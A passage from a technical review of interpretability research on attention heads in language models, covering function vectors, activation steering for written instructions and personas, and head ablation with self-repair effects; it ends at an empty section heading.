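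The last column mostly avoids this problem, because multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change it. It compares demonstrations with instructions by the share of the top 100 heads' combined score that comes from the top 10. That share is 1.6 to 2.2 times as large for demonstrations in all 12 models that Davidson and colleagues tested. The scores for instructions are therefore more evenly spread, which supports "diffuse" better than the low top scores alone do.

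It's less clear whether each instruction is spread across many heads. The scores are averages over dozens of tasks, so, as with the IFEval sweep, they could look just as flat if each instruction relied on its own few heads. Researchers could settle this by choosing heads separately for each written instruction and measuring how concentrated each instruction's scores are. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* chose heads separately for each task, but only with demonstrations, not written instructions.

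In OLMo 2, the instruction vectors worked better after post-training, even though the gap between demonstration and instruction scores for the top 20 heads grew from 2.1 to 2.7. Lower instruction scores relative to demonstration scores therefore don't mean that the top 20 heads make a worse vector.

Davidson and colleagues were surprised that the method worked on instructions, because they had expected the many ways of wording a request to produce representations too diffuse for a few heads to capture. But they set the limit of 20 heads themselves and don't report how accuracy changes with more or fewer. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) builds its function vectors for Llama 2 7B from 100 heads, five times as many as Todd and colleagues used in the same model. Plotting accuracy against the number of heads, for both demonstrations and instructions, would be more informative than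 any single cut-off. If instructions are more diffuse, their accuracy should level off at a higher number of heads.

Davidson and colleagues also built two hybrid vectors. One used the instruction heads' average outputs from demonstration prompts, and the other used the demonstration heads' average outputs from instruction prompts. Both worked less well than the ordinary vectors, though the first usually lost less accuracy. The causal scores seemed consistent with this. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, instruction heads had an average effect of 0.0037 with demonstrations, compared with 0.0019 for demonstration heads with instructions. They infer that models follow instructions using heads that play a minor role in learning from demonstrations, and that the main demonstration heads are less useful for instructions.

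The demonstration heads transfer better than the instruction heads when scores are compared with what the best heads achieve on each kind of prompt, which is the opposite of the asymmetry that Davidson and colleagues describe. With demonstrations, the demonstration heads average 0.0147, and the instruction heads reach 25% of that. With instructions, the instruction heads average 0.0067, and the demonstration heads reach 28% of that. In the other three models, the instruction heads reach 16 to 23% and the demonstration heads 33 to 50%.

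They argue that the asymmetry isn't just a result of larger effects in the demonstration setting, because the median effect over all heads is higher with instructions. But those medians are hundreds of times smaller than the top heads' scores. Most heads have almost no effect in either setting, so the median is weak evidence about the few with large effects. The accuracy of the hybrid vectors is separate evidence, but the hybrids differ in both their heads and the prompts that supplied the activations. If demonstrations produce a stronger signal in whichever heads are recorded, the first hybrid would do better for that reason.

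### Recognising a task and learning it

Even when a prompt conveys the task through demonstrations, heads can contribute in different ways. Suppose a prompt shows film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative". The model has to recognise that the answer should be one of these two words and learn which word goes with which kind of review. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for separate heads for these two jobs.

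They scored each head by its direct contribution to the logits. Each label $y$ has a vector $w_y$ in the model's final matrix, and a head with output $a$ adds $a\cdot w_y$ to that label's logit. The recognition score is the length of the part of $a$ that lies in the subspace spanned by all the label vectors. The learning score measures how far that part favours the correct label $y^*$ over the others:

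$$\text{TR}=\lVert \text{Proj}_{\mathbb Y}\,a\rVert,\qquad \text{TL}=\frac{\text{mean}_{y'\neq y^*}\;a\cdot(w_{y^*}-w_{y'})}{\lVert \text{Proj}_{\mathbb Y}\,a\rVert}.$$

Suppose the vectors for "positive" and "negative" are perpendicular and each have length 1, and the review is positive. A head that adds 3 to both logits has a recognition score of 4.2 and a learning score of 0. It makes the model more likely to use one of the two labels but doesn't help it choose between them. A head that adds 1 to "positive" and subtracts 1 from "negative" scores 1.4 on both measures. A head that adds and subtracts only 0.01 also has a learning score of 1.4, because the division removes the size of the output. Some of the heads with the highest learning scores may therefore have very little effect on the model's choice.

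Yang and colleagues took the top 3% of heads on each score, about 31 in Llama 3 8B, for seven classification datasets. The recognition heads were in deeper layers, attended more to the labels in the demonstrations, and overlapped heavily with induction heads. The learning heads attended more to the query. The recognition heads were much more consistent across datasets.

Removing the recognition heads cut the share of replies that used an allowed label from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy collapsed with it. Removing the learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but the share of allowed labels by only about 10%, so the model still usually gave an allowed label but often chose the wrong one. When the researchers scrambled the letters in the demonstration texts, leaving no mapping to learn, removing the learning heads had little effect.

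The heads most useful for steering depended on the task. In classification without demonstrations, a vector built from the recognition heads restored most of the lost accuracy, and one built from the learning heads restored less. When Yang and colleagues then asked for positive or negative film reviews of up to 30 words, which another language model rated, the learning heads gave the better vector. A film review has no short list of allowed answers, so the recognition heads have less to narrow down.

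Most written instructions are more like the review task than like choosing between two labels. Function vectors have a similar limitation, because the causal indirect effect uses the probability of the first token of a known right answer. This works reasonably well for "Answer in JSON", since the reply should open with a brace, but not for "Write at least 400 words", since almost any first token is compatible with it. Davidson and colleagues used 50 datasets of simple tasks with short answers, and left out several classification datasets because the instructions often didn't specify the form of the answer.

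### A second method and a second list

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, select heads without shuffling labels or replacing outputs. They ask how far a head's output on a task departs from what it usually writes. Their prompts end in a colon, so they first estimate what each head adds to the stream at a colon in ordinary text:

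$$\hat z=\sum_{u}P_u\,v(c_u).$$

Here $P_u$ is the average attention that a colon pays to tokens of type $u$ across a large collection of text, $c_u$ is the average residual stream vector for that type of token, and $v(c_u)$ is the value the head would copy from it. The head's deviation on a task is its average output $z$ at the final colon of the task's prompts, minus this estimate:

$$r=\mathbb E_{\text{task prompts}}[\,z\,]-\hat z.$$

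The method keeps the ten heads with the longest deviation vectors. A head that writes the same large vector at every colon has a small deviation on any task. Once the averages for ordinary text have been computed, the method needs only one run of the model per prompt, while causal tracing needs a separate run for each head on each shuffled prompt.

Adler and colleagues compared both methods on six demonstrated tasks in Gemma 2 2B, which has 208 heads. For each set of heads, they built one vector by adding up the raw average outputs, as Todd and colleagues do, and another by adding up the deviations. The table gives the share of right answers on 120 queries without demonstrations.

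| Task | Heads in both top tens | Causal heads, raw | Causal heads, deviation | Mean-field heads, raw | Mean-field heads, deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 2 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Capital | 2–3 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Past tense | 3 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Language | 2 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Currency | 2–3 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Translation | 2 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

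Two random sets of ten heads would share about 0.5 on average, so the causal and mean-field methods agree more than chance but still disagree about most of the heads. On antonyms, their sets share two of ten heads, and both give a vector that works most of the time. On capitals and currencies, only the causal heads work, while on translation the mean-field heads do clearly better.

The choice of vector matters almost as much as the choice of heads. Replacing the causal heads' raw outputs with deviations raised accuracy on past tenses from 0.47 to 0.87. A function vector may therefore perform poorly because of how researchers built it, even when they chose suitable heads. Adding each head's contribution at its own layer also generally worked better than adding one combined vector.

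Two sets of heads that can each transport a task may still depend on each other. The mean-field heads were mostly in layers 6 to 9 and the causal heads in layers 12 to 15, so the earlier heads might write a signal that the later heads read and pass on. Supplying either set's output would then start the task, but removing either set could stop it. To test whether the sets are redundant or work in sequence, researchers could remove one set while the model reads ordinary demonstrations and see whether the other still carries the task.

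In GPT-J, the methods' selections overlapped more. The mean-field method picked 4 to 7 of Todd and colleagues' ten heads, depending on the task, compared with 0.2 expected by chance. Both sets worked equally well on the three tasks tested, while random sets of ten had almost no effect. Adler and colleagues also repeated the causal search in GPT-J one task at a time. They recovered only 7 or 8 of the ten heads that Todd and colleagues had found by averaging over about 40 tasks, so the choice of tasks affects which heads are found even when the model and method stay the same.

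In GPT-2 small, a much weaker model, the deviation vector for capitals made the model name a capital city on all 120 queries, but the city was wrong on 119 of them. This resembles the split that Yang and colleagues describe, since the vector conveyed the kind of answer but not the mapping from query to answer. A test that checked only whether the reply was a capital would have given this vector a perfect score.

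### What a list of heads depends on

Which heads are listed for a task therefore depends on the type of prompt, the tasks, the uninformative baseline, the score, the token position and the cut-off. The lists aren't arbitrary. They overlap far more than random sets would, and Davidson and colleagues found that the 20 heads with the smallest effects produced vectors that did nothing. But a head's absence from one list is weak evidence that it plays no part in the task.

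In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view with a different method. They learn a gate for each head that scales its output, and classify heads by whether they help, hinder or don't affect a task. In Llama 3 models, they found several small sets of heads that were each sufficient for a task, and found that a head's role depended on which other heads were active. They also report that following instructions and learning from demonstrations rely on separable mechanisms, which fits the small overlap that Davidson and colleagues found.

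If a head's role depends on the other heads, scoring heads one at a time can't fully describe the set. In the toy case where any one of three heads is enough to produce JSON, all three would get high scores. A top 20 chosen this way could include several heads that have the same effect and leave out one that helps only in combination with others.

These lists also measure something different from PASTA's head profiling, because causal tracing replaces a head's output, while profiling changes where the head attends. A head that already attends mostly to the instruction could have a large causal effect but gain almost nothing from attention steering. Nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of list for the same written instructions in the same model.

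A simple extension of Davidson and colleagues' experiment would test how arbitrary the cut-off of 20 heads is. Their control sets contained the heads with the smallest effects and those with the most negative effects, which the top 20 could most easily outperform. A more informative test would use heads ranked 21 to 40, and then 41 to 60. If those sets also produced working vectors, many more than 20 heads would be able to convey an instruction. If accuracy dropped sharply after the first 20, the case for a small set would be much stronger, even though the heads' scores are fairly flat.

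## Adding task vectors at one site or at many

Todd and colleagues summed the outputs of selected heads and inserted the sum at one layer. A researcher can also return each output to the head it came from, or add a vector computed from the whole residual stream rather than from individual heads. Experiments with these methods test whether they can control a model's behavior. Some study stated instructions, and others study demonstrations or personas.

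A vector added at one layer remains in the residual stream, where every later head can read it. Steering at one layer might therefore work because many later heads use the vector. Attention steering at a single head is much narrower, since it directly changes only what that head copies.

### Matching the size of the change

Suppose, as in the toy case, that the model writes JSON when the JSON signal in the stream reaches 3. Adding a vector worth 1 at one layer fails, while adding one at each of three layers succeeds. A single vector worth 3 would also succeed, so this comparison doesn't show that using more sites helps.

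If a researcher adds $n$ vectors, each of length $r$, the length of their sum depends on their directions:

$$\Big\lVert\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i\Big\rVert=\begin{cases}nr & \text{if they all point the same way}\\ \sqrt{n}\,r & \text{if they are all perpendicular.}\end{cases}$$

Eight copies of one vector add up to a vector eight times as long, while eight perpendicular vectors of equal length add up to one only about 2.8 times as long. The researcher should at least scale the vectors so that the totals match before attributing a stronger effect to the number of sites.

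Equal length doesn't guarantee equal influence, however. The stream usually gets longer with depth, and each layer rescales it before using it, so a vector of a given length tends to matter less at layer 24 than at layer 8. A more informative test would try a range of strengths for each arrangement and compare the results at equal levels of side effects. For example, it could measure how often each arrangement produces valid JSON before the text becomes incoherent.

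### One layer, for stated instructions

The main test of single-layer steering on stated instructions is *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025). It used four instruction-tuned models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters, and instructions from IFEval about format, length, and words to include or avoid.

For each format instruction, they paired requests such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with the same requests plus the instruction. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, subtracted the average without the instruction from the average with it, and scaled the difference to a length of 1. This gave a direction $u$. During generation they added $cu$ at one layer, at every token position, with

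$$c=\bar z-x\cdot u .$$

Here $x$ is the current activation, and $\bar z$ is the average value of $x\cdot u$ on prompts that contain the instruction. If that average is 50 and the current value is 12, the method adds 38. If the instruction is already in the prompt and the current value is 48, it adds only 2. SpotLight likewise adds only what is needed to reach a target, but this formula also reduces values above the target.

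Stolfo and colleagues chose the layer separately for each instruction and model. They steered at a range of layers, scored each one on held-out prompts, and measured the perplexity of the replies with GPT-2. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict, and a very low value often means the reply repeats itself. They rejected any layer that produced such replies and kept the most accurate of the rest. If no layer beat the unsteered model, they didn't steer.

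The chosen layers varied widely. In Phi-3, which has 32 layers, the chosen layer for writing in lowercase was 18 when the prompt lacked the instruction and 30 when the prompt included it. For other format instructions, it ranged from 6 to 28. This is weak evidence that the instructions act at different depths, because the held-out set had only eight prompts per instruction. If ten layers all had a true success rate of 50% and their results were independent, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one scored 7 or 8 out of 8.

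Stolfo and colleagues then tested the vectors on 163 IFEval prompts about format. With the instruction deleted, the models satisfied it by accident about 10% of the time, and steering raised this to about 30%. With the written instruction and no steering, they satisfied it 60 to 90% of the time. So adding a vector at one layer can produce part of an instruction's effect, but usually much less than the written instruction does. When the prompt also included the instruction, adding the vector noticeably improved compliance in two of the four models, but only Phi-3's improvement was statistically significant at the 1% level.

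Results for individual instructions varied widely around these averages. For replies entirely in lowercase or capitals, steering worked better than written instructions in Phi-3 and the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B. For JSON without a written instruction, no layer passed the selection procedure in three of the four models. Yet the JSON vector at layer 18 of Phi-3 was clearly related to JSON, since the highest-scoring tokens included an opening brace and "json" when the researchers multiplied it by the model's final matrix. Constantly favouring such tokens may help the model start a JSON reply, but valid JSON also needs the right symbol at each later point.

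Averaging also loses details that differ between prompts. One IFEval instruction asks the model to end with an exact sentence, which changes from prompt to prompt. A vector averaged over those prompts might convey that the reply needs a set ending, but not which sentence to use. Steering helped little with this instruction. For an instruction to reply with one of three fixed phrases, no layer was usable in any model. When steered to include a title in double angle brackets, models sometimes produced a string of brackets.

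Length was easier to control, perhaps because it's a matter of degree. The researchers made one vector from requests to be brief and added it at layer 12 of Phi-3. Asked for a film plot, the model wrote 324 words without steering, 203 at a strength of 10, 81 at 20 and 23 at 40. The vector also gave a significant improvement at every sentence limit set in the prompt, from one to five.

For word instructions, they computed a separate vector for each word and added it in the last quarter of the layers. To exclude a word, they first tried a vector computed from prompts such as "ensure the word does not appear", but it raised the word's logit. Subtracting the vector for including the word worked. This suggests that steering so late mostly makes particular tokens more or less likely, so the result may be little evidence of how the model carries the instruction from the prompt.

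Steering sometimes damaged the replies. One reply in capitals repeated the same few sentences, and another listed Kentucky, Missouri and Mississippi among the original thirteen colonies. On average, though, steering without the written instruction lowered quality about as much as the written instruction did, since constraints make replies less complete either way.

They also steered Phi-3 to follow two instructions at once, such as writing in lowercase and avoiding a certain word, by adding each instruction's vector at its own chosen layer. Compliance with both instructions improved. They didn't spread the vector for a single instruction over several layers, so their results show that steering at one layer can give partial control, but not whether steering at more layers would give better control.

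### Three heads, for a persona

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, argue that only three heads control persona in each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They studied six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser" (chronically helpless). For each persona, they ran the model with system prompts meant to elicit the trait and with neutral ones. They averaged the activations over all reply tokens in each condition, then subtracted the neutral average from the trait average.

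They then tracked this difference through the layers. In Qwen its direction changed gradually at first, turned sharply at the attention part of layer 20, and stayed nearly constant afterwards. In Llama the turn came at layer 14. To find the heads responsible, they split that layer's persona vector into one contribution per head and scored each head by

$$s_i=d_i\cdot\sum_j d_j ,$$

where $d_i$ is head $i$'s contribution after the output matrix. The same three heads in each model scored highly for all six personas.

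Steering single heads supported this choice, since heads with higher scores tended to have larger effects. Vector length explains part of that relationship, because the researchers multiplied each head's own vector by the same coefficient, 7.5. A head with a longer vector was therefore steered more strongly, and it also tended to have a higher score. Ranking the heads by direction alone gave a consistent order, which makes the choice of heads more convincing.

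Their main comparison accounts for steering strength much better. They varied the coefficient at five sites, and GPT-4.1-mini rated every reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. They then computed the average trait score each site could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above. The table gives the results for making Qwen humorous under neutral system prompts.

| Vector and where it goes | Trait score at acceptable coherence |
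|---|---|
| Whole stream, after the feed-forward network | 17.8 |
| Whole stream, after attention | 29.6 |
| Whole attention output | 28.9 |
| Three style heads | 60.7 |
| Three style heads and the heads that oppose them | 41.1 |

The three heads gave the best score in 11 of 12 tests of inducing or suppressing a persona in Qwen, and in 9 of 12 in Llama. In Llama, the exceptions were inducing evil, sycophancy and hallucination, where adding the whole-stream vector after attention worked best. For hallucination, that vector scored 56.3, compared with 38.5 for the three heads.

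These results are stronger evidence for choosing the vector carefully than for intervening at few sites. A layer adds its heads' outputs together, so adding vectors to three heads in one layer is the same as adding one combined vector to the residual stream just after attention. Within one layer, the whole-attention vector and the three-head vector therefore enter the stream at the same place and differ only in direction. Izawa and colleagues suggest that vectors from the whole stream carry unrelated material that harms coherence. A vector built from three heads would leave out much of that material.

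Persona may also be a special case. It affects the whole reply similarly, so an average over all the reply's tokens can capture it. An instruction to end with an exact sentence, or to close every JSON brace, requires different outputs at different points. The researchers also removed the high-scoring heads in layer 20 of Qwen and found no drop in IFEval scores, so those heads don't seem necessary for following instructions about format and length.

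However, the personas came from written system prompts, which are instructions, so the IFEval result doesn't show that the heads are unrelated to instructions. The result fits the idea that instructions about character and format may depend on different heads. IFEval can't test instructions about tone, so a direct test would remove the same heads and compare how well the model follows "answer cheerfully" and "answer in JSON" on the same questions.

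Even persona may depend on more than three heads. In the removal experiment, the trait score fell sharply as the researchers silenced high-scoring heads in layers 20, 15 and 19 in turn. Two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, had style heads in several layers. Izawa and colleagues suggest that larger models spread such functions more widely, but these two models also have different designs, so size may not be the reason.

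Their experiments are also a reason for caution about steering studies that rely on IFEval. As they increased the steering strength, the output became incoherent before IFEval scores fell much. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, barely changed. Separate quality ratings, like those of Stolfo and colleagues, are therefore important.

In a much smaller test, posted on a forum in 2026, intervening at 17 heads also repaired a model better than a single direction did. The test used only 36 questions and one judge, so the result is only suggestive.

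### Twenty heads across several layers, for stated instructions

Heads in different layers give a more direct test of spreading an intervention, because one vector at one point can't replace them. In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with the written instructions that Davidson and colleagues had used. They selected 20 heads in each of three instruction-tuned models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B) and averaged each head's output over prompts with the instruction.

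They then gave the model only the query, without the instruction, and either added the sum of the 20 averages at the single layer that worked best or returned each average to the head it came from. Returning each average to its own head was more accurate in every model and with both of their methods for choosing heads, by up to 15.6 percentage points.

The gain probably doesn't come only from the total size of the insertion, because both conditions insert the same 20 average outputs. If the researchers add the averages, the totals are equal, but if they replace the heads' current outputs, the net change is each average minus what the head would have written anyway. The vectors also enter at different depths, where the residual stream's vectors differ in length, and the experiment didn't vary the strength. The summed vector might have been too weak, since doubling a vector had helped in some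 of Davidson and colleagues' models. Repeating the comparison with the sum multiplied by 1.5, 2 and 3 would show whether more strength closes the gap.

Timing is another possible explanation. Suppose a head in layer 9 normally writes something that a head in layer 11 reads, and a third selected head writes in layer 14. If all their outputs are added at layer 12, the layer 9 output arrives too late for the layer 11 head to read, and the layer 14 output arrives earlier than usual. Adding each output back at its own head preserves the order. Adler and colleagues' similar result with demonstrations fits this explanation.

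The choice of heads mattered at least as much as where their outputs were added. Pham and colleagues compared causal tracing with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the right answer, dividing the credit for it among earlier components of the network. A head scores highly if much of the credit passes through its attention to the words that define the task, such as "country" in "Predict the country of the capital city". Replacing causal tracing with relevance propagation raised accuracy by up to 19.4 points. Relevance propagation was also about 500 times as fast on average, because it needs only one forward and one backward pass per prompt.

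The two methods chose mostly different heads. When Pham and colleagues used one set of heads for every task, the causal method largely failed at capitalising words and translating, while the relevance-based method had some success. When they chose heads separately for each task, the causal method did about as well as the relevance-based one. So choosing heads by averaging over many tasks can miss the ones that matter for a particular instruction, as the earlier doubts about Davidson and colleagues' flat causal scores suggested.

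The researchers also tried their method on an ordinary sentence, using heads and outputs from an English-to-Spanish translation task. After "I love Yellowstone National Park", the model replied in English with the standard function vector. With the combined method, its reply began in English and switched to Spanish, but didn't translate the sentence. The combined method changed both which heads it used and how it put their outputs back into the model, so this example doesn't show which change helped. The vector seems to have conveyed the language better than the task of translating.

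### Half of all heads, for demonstrated tasks

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings*, let training decide which heads should receive task information. They first averaged every head's output at the last token of 50 prompts, each with ten demonstrations. They then gave the model a query without demonstrations and replaced each head's output $o$ at the last token with a mixture of $o$ and that head's average $t$:

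$$o'=(1-\alpha)\,o+\alpha\,t,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1 .$$

A head behaves as usual when its $\alpha$ is 0 and outputs what it typically would after demonstrations when its $\alpha$ is 1. Training adjusted the 1,024 values of $\alpha$ in Llama 3.1 8B to make the right answers more likely, without changing the model or the averages.

This method averaged 90.0% accuracy on 57 demonstrated tasks, such as giving antonyms or picking the third word in a list. The base model scored 9.9% with the query alone and 76.8% with ten demonstrations in the prompt, while a standard function vector scored 33.2%. Unlike the function vector, this method used labelled examples to adjust its settings for each task, so the number of heads doesn't explain the whole difference between them.

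Mixing also limits the size of the change at each head. The new output can't be longer than the longer of $o$ and $t$, so no head has to write an unnaturally large vector. The total change still tends to grow as more heads take part. Here about half of them did, since the trained values of $\alpha$ clustered near 0 and 1, with roughly 500 heads on each side of 0.5.

The model may need fewer than 500 heads for a task. Training had no penalty for using more heads, and every $\alpha$ started at 0.5. It also used Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. The $\alpha$ of a head with a tiny but consistent effect can therefore move towards 0 or 1 almost as quickly as that of an important head. Adding a penalty for each head used, and increasing it until accuracy fell, would give a better estimate of how many heads matter.

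A further test varied which heads were changed while keeping their number similar. When the researchers fully replaced the outputs of the heads with $\alpha$ above 0.5, accuracy was 88.9%. When they replaced the outputs of the other half, accuracy was 3.7%, lower than with no replacement. Both replacements used averages from the same demonstrations, so spreading task information across many heads doesn't help if they are the wrong heads. The total magnitude of the change may still have differed between the two.

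Park and colleagues also tried selecting heads from only one third of the layers at a time. Accuracy was 81.5% with the first third, 84.9% with the middle third and 44.4% with the last third, compared with 90.0% when they selected from the whole model. This suggests some benefit from spreading the intervention. But the first and middle thirds share no heads, and using either one gave higher accuracy than putting ten demonstrations in the prompt, so there is also redundancy in which heads can be used to control the model.

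This redundancy may not mean there are two independent routes, though. As with Adler and colleagues' two sets of heads, the earlier heads might normally pass task information to the later ones. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could insert the information in the first third and hold the middle heads at their outputs for the bare query. If accuracy stayed high, the early heads would have another route to the answer. The poor result for the last third fits either explanation, because few layers remain to use what those heads write.

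The useful heads also varied between tasks. In one experiment, the model had to pick the only adjective from a list of five words, and the researchers inserted the heads' average outputs from that same task. Accuracy was 94.3% with the heads chosen for that task, but 4.8% with the heads chosen for picking the only verb from a list. Translation tasks were more alike. On German, the heads chosen for French reached 71.4%, slightly better than the 68.2% for the heads chosen for German.

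This fits the earlier suggestion that each of IFEval's instruction types could rely on its own heads. However, the trained selection of heads can also contain information about the task. Guessing from five words would give 20%, so a score of 4.8% could mean that the verb heads steered the model towards verbs, even though the inserted outputs came from the adjective task. The difference between the two sets of heads may therefore exaggerate how separate the tasks are in ordinary runs.

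### From one trained vector to forty

In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, the researchers added an adjustable vector at one or more sites and trained the vectors to make the right answer more likely, while keeping the model fixed. They used Llama 3.1 8B and seven tasks usually taught through demonstrations, including naming capitals and classifying film reviews. Training can adjust the size of each vector, so it can reach a suitable strength for each arrangement. The table compares these trained vectors with function vectors.

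| Sites | Trained vectors | Function vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 16, last token | 83.5% | 37.3% |
| Layer 16, fourth token | 78.4% | 2.7% |
| Layer 16, last five tokens | 86.4% | 31.9% |
| Every fourth layer, last token | 82.4% | 6.1% |
| Every fourth layer, last five tokens | 51.4% | 0.4% |

Adding function vectors at more layers cut the score from 37.3% to 6.1%, but each layer received a full copy of the vector, which made the total about eight times as large. The drop may come from steering too strongly, so it is weak evidence about the effect of using more layers. Dividing each copy by eight would be a simple way to check.

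The trained vectors allow a fairer comparison, and with them, using more layers did not help. Eight layers scored 1 point lower than one, while five token positions at one layer scored 3 points higher than one position. Using both more layers and more positions did much worse, even though 40 vectors can do anything one can, since training could have set the other 39 to zero. The researchers suggest that so many adjustable vectors overfit the simpler tasks, fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones.

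The layer at which a single trained vector was added mattered less than it did for function vectors. Vectors in early layers matched or beat demonstrations, and those in late layers were less accurate but still useful. Early and late vectors seem to work differently. When multiplied by the model's final matrix, early vectors favoured unrelated tokens, while late ones favoured the task's answer words. On the film review task, later layers roughly rotated an early vector towards those words, but mainly stretched a late vector, which already pointed towards them. Steering at late layers can therefore succeed by promoting the answer words directly, as the late vectors for the instruction to include a word probably do.

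The experiments also show how a vector at one site can depend on many heads. The researchers added a trained vector at a middle layer and calculated each later head's output in response to it, ignoring differences in attention. They combined these outputs, rescaled the result to the original vector's length, and inserted it in place of the original. They also added the original vector at the final layer to restore its direct effect, which they found made little difference. The reconstruction recovered much of the gain in accuracy. Because the lengths matched, the recovery can't come from adding a larger vector at the middle layer. The equivalent reconstruction from feed-forward networks recovered much less.

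They then removed the 10% of later heads that seemed most important for using the vector, about 50 heads when the vector is added at layer 16. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of heads at random. Many of the important heads were just after the injection layer, and others were in the final layers. So success from adding a vector at one site doesn't imply that a single component produces the effect.

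A trained vector may also differ from anything the model produces when it reads an instruction, because training adjusts the vector only to raise the probability of the right answers. The researchers trained one on SNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, with "true" and "false" as the answers. It scored 46% on RTE, a similar task with the same two answers, where guessing would give about 50%. On five tasks with other answers, it scored between 0 and 1.3%. At least outside its own task, this vector seems to convey which words to answer with, but not how to choose between them.

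## Removing heads, and why single-site changes are unreliable

Trained vectors show what a model can do with an inserted signal. To find out what the model relies on when it processes an ordinary prompt, researchers remove components. Removing one attention head often has little effect. Paul Michel and colleagues showed in 2019 that ablating individual heads need not reduce performance significantly, as Rushing and Nanda (2024) note in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. But some heads matter much more. Accuracy collapsed when Yang and colleagues removed the 3% of heads that recognise a task from demonstrations.

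If removing a head barely hurts performance, the head may do nothing for the task, or other heads may do the same work. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) suggests that the residual stream lets training build something like several shallow networks side by side, so cutting one path leaves the others intact. Later components may also change their output after the removal and recover some of the lost performance, an effect called self-repair. Components that compensate for a missing signal might also counteract one added by steering.

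### Backup heads

The best-known case comes from a 2022 study of GPT-2 small by Kevin Wang and colleagues. The model reads "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Three heads, called name movers, help write that name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Eight backup heads take over. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the individual effects added together.

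Removing a backup head does little while the name mover heads still work, so Gong and colleagues measure each head's effect with and without the name movers and rank the heads by how much the effect grows when the name movers are absent. This ranking separated the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.60 for ranking heads by the damage from removing each one alone.

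The researchers also removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage. The ranking then scored 0.40, no better than guessing, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers. When they removed the name movers and held the highest-ranked heads at their normal outputs, the gap between the two names shrank sharply. This is good evidence that those heads compensate for the missing name movers.

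### What a small loss can hide

Suppose a head directly adds 2 to the logit of the right token, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.6. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's own direct effect (DE):

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}=-0.6-(-2)=1.4 .$$

The rest of the model has recovered 1.4 of the 2 logits. A researcher who ranked heads by the damage from removal would score this head at 0.6, less than a third of what it writes in a normal run, and place it below a head that writes only 1 logit but has no backup.

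How misleading the 0.6 is depends on where the 1.4 comes from. A backup head might write nothing in a normal run and add 1.4 only when the original head is removed. The original head then supplies 2 logits in a normal run, and 0.6 understates its contribution. Alternatively, a later component might subtract 1.4 in response to the head's output and stop when the head is removed. The head and this component together then add only 0.6 in a normal run, so the ablation result correctly gives the head's net effect and understates only what the head itself writes.

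These two cases can give different predictions for steering. If someone doubles the head's output and the backup stays inactive, the logit rises by 2. If a counterweight responds in proportion, it subtracts another 1.4, so the logit rises by only 0.6. Evidence of self-repair after removal therefore doesn't show whether a model will counteract an added signal.

Part of the recovery may need no response from any head or neuron. Before its final matrix, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a helpful head usually shortens the stream, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. If the factor falls from $S$ to $S'$, Rushing and Nanda show that

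$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

With an original logit of 15 and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02, the change is 0.30 − 2.04, or −1.74, so rescaling alone recovers 0.26. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers.

The 70% recovery in the example is realistic. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family as it completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For middle layers, changes in later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more. Late feed-forward layers, which often lower the leading token's logit, lowered it less.

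Wang and colleagues suggested that backups arise from dropout, a training method that switches off parts of the network at random. McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single heads and ordinary text, in several families of models. They found self-repair in many later layers, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original effect, so removing the head improved the prediction. A few neurons in the last feed-forward layer often did much of the repair, but which neurons did so varied between prompts.

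None of these experiments removed heads while a model was following a stated instruction. They also scored only a single next token, so they provide little evidence about constraints that apply to a whole reply, such as a minimum length.

### Backups and counterweights

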